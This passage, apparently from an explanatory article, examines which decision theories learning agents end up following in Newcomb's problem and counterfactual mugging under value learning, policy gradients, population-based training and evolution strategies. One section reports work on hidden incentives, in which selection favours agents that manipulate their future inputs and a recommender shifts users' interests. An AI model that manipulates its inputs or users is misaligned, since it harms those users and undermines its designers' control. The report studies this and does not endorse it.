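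Even then, payers would settle at about 52% of the population, because only 1% of the agents are replaced in each generation and selection would be weak compared with the random reassignments. At Nesov's stakes, payers would reach about 99%.

Topper also ran a guessing game in which agents try to name two thirds of the average guess. Functional decision theorists made up about 78% of the final population and causal decision theorists 22%. This result is weaker evidence, because Topper's causal decision theorists left one another out when estimating the average. Topper acknowledges that this makes their behavior rather shallow.

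### What value learners settle on

Topper's agents had fixed rules, and only the population changed. In reinforcement learning, a single agent changes its own behavior in response to rewards. Many such agents are value learners, which estimate the return that follows each action in each situation and mostly take the action with the highest estimate.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied value learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability π, and that box contains a reward of 10 with probability π and 0 otherwise. Taking both boxes always adds 5. The policy's expected return is 5 + 5π, so always taking one box is best. But at any fixed π, the learner observes that taking both boxes yields 5 more on average.

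If a value learner settles on a policy, that policy is provably ratifiable, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so the learner ends with a payoff of 5 when it could have had 10 by taking one box.

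The same argument applies to counterfactual mugging, because refusing after tails has a higher payoff than paying under every policy. A value learner that keeps exploring can therefore only settle on refusing. A learner that stops exploring could keep paying if it began with a very low estimate for refusing and never tried it.

Ratifiable policies are not always bad. In another of their problems, the agent chooses between two cities and Death goes to the one where he predicts the agent will be. When the payoffs make one city less dangerous, the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time, and this policy is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues simulated learners for 5,000 steps, with 20,000 runs for most settings and 510,000 for some. The learners reliably found the best policy if they reduced their exploration slowly enough. In other problems, learners can't settle on any policy.

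What the predictor predicts also matters. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor foresees the agent's actual action with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. The earlier paper *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported that unmodified learners chose the action with the highest expected utility in its versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Bell and colleagues also cite 2001 work by Albert and Heiner, in which the learner assigns values to whole policies. Such learners usually converge to the best policy they consider.

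In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) proposed a broader class of environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. Omega is one such environment. The researchers suggested measuring an agent's capacity for self-reflection by its average performance across many environments of this type.

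An agent can also avoid the problem by planning over policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that picks the policy with the best worst-case expected value. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. It took one box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate, which is optimal. However, the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

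The agent's update rule is more relevant to counterfactual mugging than the agent's result on Newcomb's problem. When an observation rules out a branch, the rule keeps that branch's value as a constant instead of discarding it. If the agent's model lets rewards depend on its policy, then after the coin lands tails at Nesov's stakes, the paying policy's expected return still includes the 5,000 that heads contributed, so the agent would still rank paying above refusing. The Newcomb experiment didn't test this rule, because the agent observed nothing informative before it chose.

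### Policy gradients and the missing branch

Policy gradient methods adjust the agent's parameters directly, making an action more likely if a high return came with it, without needing to estimate each action's value. Stephen Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* argues that the kind of return they use affects the decision theory the agent learns. The usual methods credit an action only with the rewards that come after it, which leads to updating. If a method instead credits each action with all the rewards in the episode, including earlier ones, Casper expects the agent to learn a form of updateless behavior, because training then optimizes the policy as a whole. He doesn't test this argument.

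Counterfactual mugging is a good test case. Let π be the probability that the agent pays when asked, and suppose that on heads the predictor gives it Bπ on average. The expected return is then

J(π) = pBπ − (1−p)cπ

and its slope is pB − (1−p)c, which is 4,950 at Nesov's stakes. A method that follows this slope raises π until the agent always pays.

A standard policy gradient method estimates the slope from samples. For each action the agent takes, it multiplies the return by a weight, which is 1/π for paying and −1/(1−π) for refusing. On tails, the agent pays with probability π and gets −c, so the average contribution is

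(1−p) × π × (1/π) × (−c) = −(1−p)c

Refusing contributes nothing because its return is zero. On heads, the agent receives a reward but takes no action, so there is no weight to multiply the reward by and it also contributes nothing. The estimated slope is −50, so training teaches the agent to refuse.

Using the whole episode's reward makes no difference, because the missing reward belongs to a different episode. Subtracting a baseline from the return doesn't help either, since the two actions' weights average to zero. Putting several muggings in one episode also doesn't help if the agent makes a new random choice each time, because the rewards from heads are then unrelated to whether the agent paid on a particular tails. Those rewards add noise to the estimate but don't change its average.

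A programmer can fix the estimate by counting the predictor's simulated choice as an action. On heads, the predictor runs the policy on the request for money, and the policy pays with probability π. If the program records this choice and credits it with the reward B, heads contributes p × π × (1/π) × B = pB, which is the missing term. With π = 1/2 and Nesov's stakes, a single episode produces an estimate of 20,000, −200 or 0, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the average is 4,950.

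| Average estimated slope | Nesov's stakes | Narrow stakes |
|---|---|---|
| True slope | 4,950 | 5 |
| Whole-episode reward, agent's own actions only | −50 | −50 |
| Predictor's simulated choices also counted | 4,950 | 5 |

If the program records only a fraction of the simulated choices, λ equals that fraction.

Casper's claim holds in some problems. Suppose Omega gives an agent 10,000 at the start of an episode if it foresees that the agent will hand over 1,000 at the end. Always paying is worth 9,000. Paying counts as a loss of 1,000 under a method that credits the final action only with later rewards, but as a gain of 9,000 under one that uses the rewards from the whole episode. The two methods differ in this way only if Omega foresees the actual choice. If Omega simulates the agent separately and the agent's choices are random, the early reward doesn't depend on the action the agent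 then takes, and paying counts as a loss of 1,000 under both methods.

### Selection among learners

Programmers sometimes combine the two kinds of process, letting agents learn individually while an outer loop copies the more successful ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that the outer loop can reward behavior that individual learning discourages.

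In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs 0.5 immediately and adds 1 to the next reward. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for constant defection. The agents learned by policy gradients from their immediate reward only, so they should have defected. The researchers wanted defection because they were studying how to keep a system from manipulating its future inputs.

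The outer loop was population-based training. At regular intervals, it replaced the lowest-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and randomly changed the learning rates. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Agents almost never learned to cooperate without the outer loop, but they often did with it, especially in large populations with short intervals. They learned to cooperate even though the outer loop scored each learner only by its reward on the last step of an interval. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards.

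Moving the learners between copies of the environment mostly prevented this, because the benefit of cooperating went to the next learner to arrive. Cooperation fell nearly to its level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and the shortest interval it still occurred up to 20% of the time. Agents would likewise pay less often in counterfactual mugging if the reward went to whichever agent came next.

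Such effects can also occur without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also trained a value learner that considered only immediate rewards, and in 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time. Its current and previous actions were usually the same, which made cooperation look better than it was. The learner came to cooperate only when they gave it a particular starting state and one artificial memory of defecting. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

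They found a similar pattern in a simple model of news recommendation with 20 learners. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Moving learners between environments did not noticeably reduce these changes.

These experiments show that selection on whole learners can favor a policy whose benefits arrive later, but not that it would favor paying Omega. Replacing the bottom fifth with the top fifth depends only on how the scores rank. With a fair coin and one flip per agent, equal numbers of payers would enter the top and bottom groups on average, so the share of payers would stay the same whatever the stakes.

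Population-based training of language models uses much smaller populations. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) compared populations of 8 and 16 members on a set of reasoning puzzles. The best test score was 79.36% with 8 members and 80.96% with 16. Each figure is the highest single evaluation of any member, so part of the difference could come from the larger population having more chances at a lucky score.

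### Perturbing whole policies

Evolution strategies avoid the missing-branch problem without recording the predictor's choices. Let θ be the model's parameters, σε the normally distributed noise that perturbs them, with σ setting its size, and F the perturbed model's score. The average of Fε/σ over many perturbations is an unbiased estimate of the slope of

E[J(θ + σε)]

The expected return is averaged over models close to the current one. Rewards are credited to the perturbation rather than to any action, so a reward on heads counts even though the agent did nothing in that episode.

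Suppose one perturbed model pays 60% of the time when asked and another pays 40%. At Nesov's stakes, their expected returns are 2,970 and 1,980. Dividing the difference of 990 by the difference of 0.2 in the probability of paying gives the true slope, 4,950. At the narrow stakes, the expected returns are 3 and 2, but the difference between the two models' scores in one pair of episodes has a standard deviation of about 90. The slope estimate from such a pair is correct on average but extremely noisy.

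The predictor has to examine each perturbed model. If it examines the original model for every candidate to save time, all candidates have the same expected reward on heads and differ only in how often they pay on tails, so the estimated slope is again −50. The scores also have to enter the estimate without rank shaping, because rank shaping discards the size of the stakes.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies for a related reason. Its reward depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Two outputs are hard to score together when training on individual examples, but evolution strategies can do this because they score the whole model. In counterfactual mugging, the reward in one situation likewise depends on what the model would do in another.

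In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to train all the parameters of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, although most researchers had thought the method impractical for models with billions of parameters. They needed only 30 perturbed models per step, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. On an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models. The gain was 17.9 points with PPO and 21.4 with GRPO in groups of 30, both common reinforcement learning methods. All methods used the same number of training evaluations.

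Qiu and colleagues made each model always choose its most likely next word, so that differences in score came only from the parameters. In counterfactual mugging, the coin would still add luck to the scores. A model with this setting also either always pays or never pays when it receives the same request. If a model pays only after its parameters change by three standard deviations of the noise, about one perturbed model in 740 pays, and a population of 30 includes one that pays in about 4% of steps. In the other 96%, the mugging provides no information about whether to pay.

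The z-scores (standardized scores) that Qiu and colleagues used could cause a further problem. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains that evolution strategies for language models normalize rewards across the population, using either ranks or z-scores. If only one model in 30 pays and the mugging is the only source of differences, the payer's z-score has the same size whether it comes out ahead or behind, as in a small GRPO group. Training therefore doesn't favor paying with one flip of a fair coin, but it does with five flips per model at Nesov's stakes, because the payer then usually comes out ahead.

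Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that normalization can harm training when the population is small. With right-or-wrong rewards and two perturbed models per step, models trained with normalization failed to improve or got worse. Training without it improved models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and question classification. Cho and Han attribute much of the apparent need for about 30 perturbed models to reward design and normalization, but caution that two are not always enough.

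They also derived a formula for how often two perturbed models get the same score, which provides no information. It depends on the model's accuracy, the number of questions per test and how much the two models' correct answers overlap. In 12 settings, the formula's predictions differed from the measured probability by 0.02 on average. Ties would be very common in counterfactual mugging if training began with a model that refuses to pay, because most small perturbations of it would also refuse.
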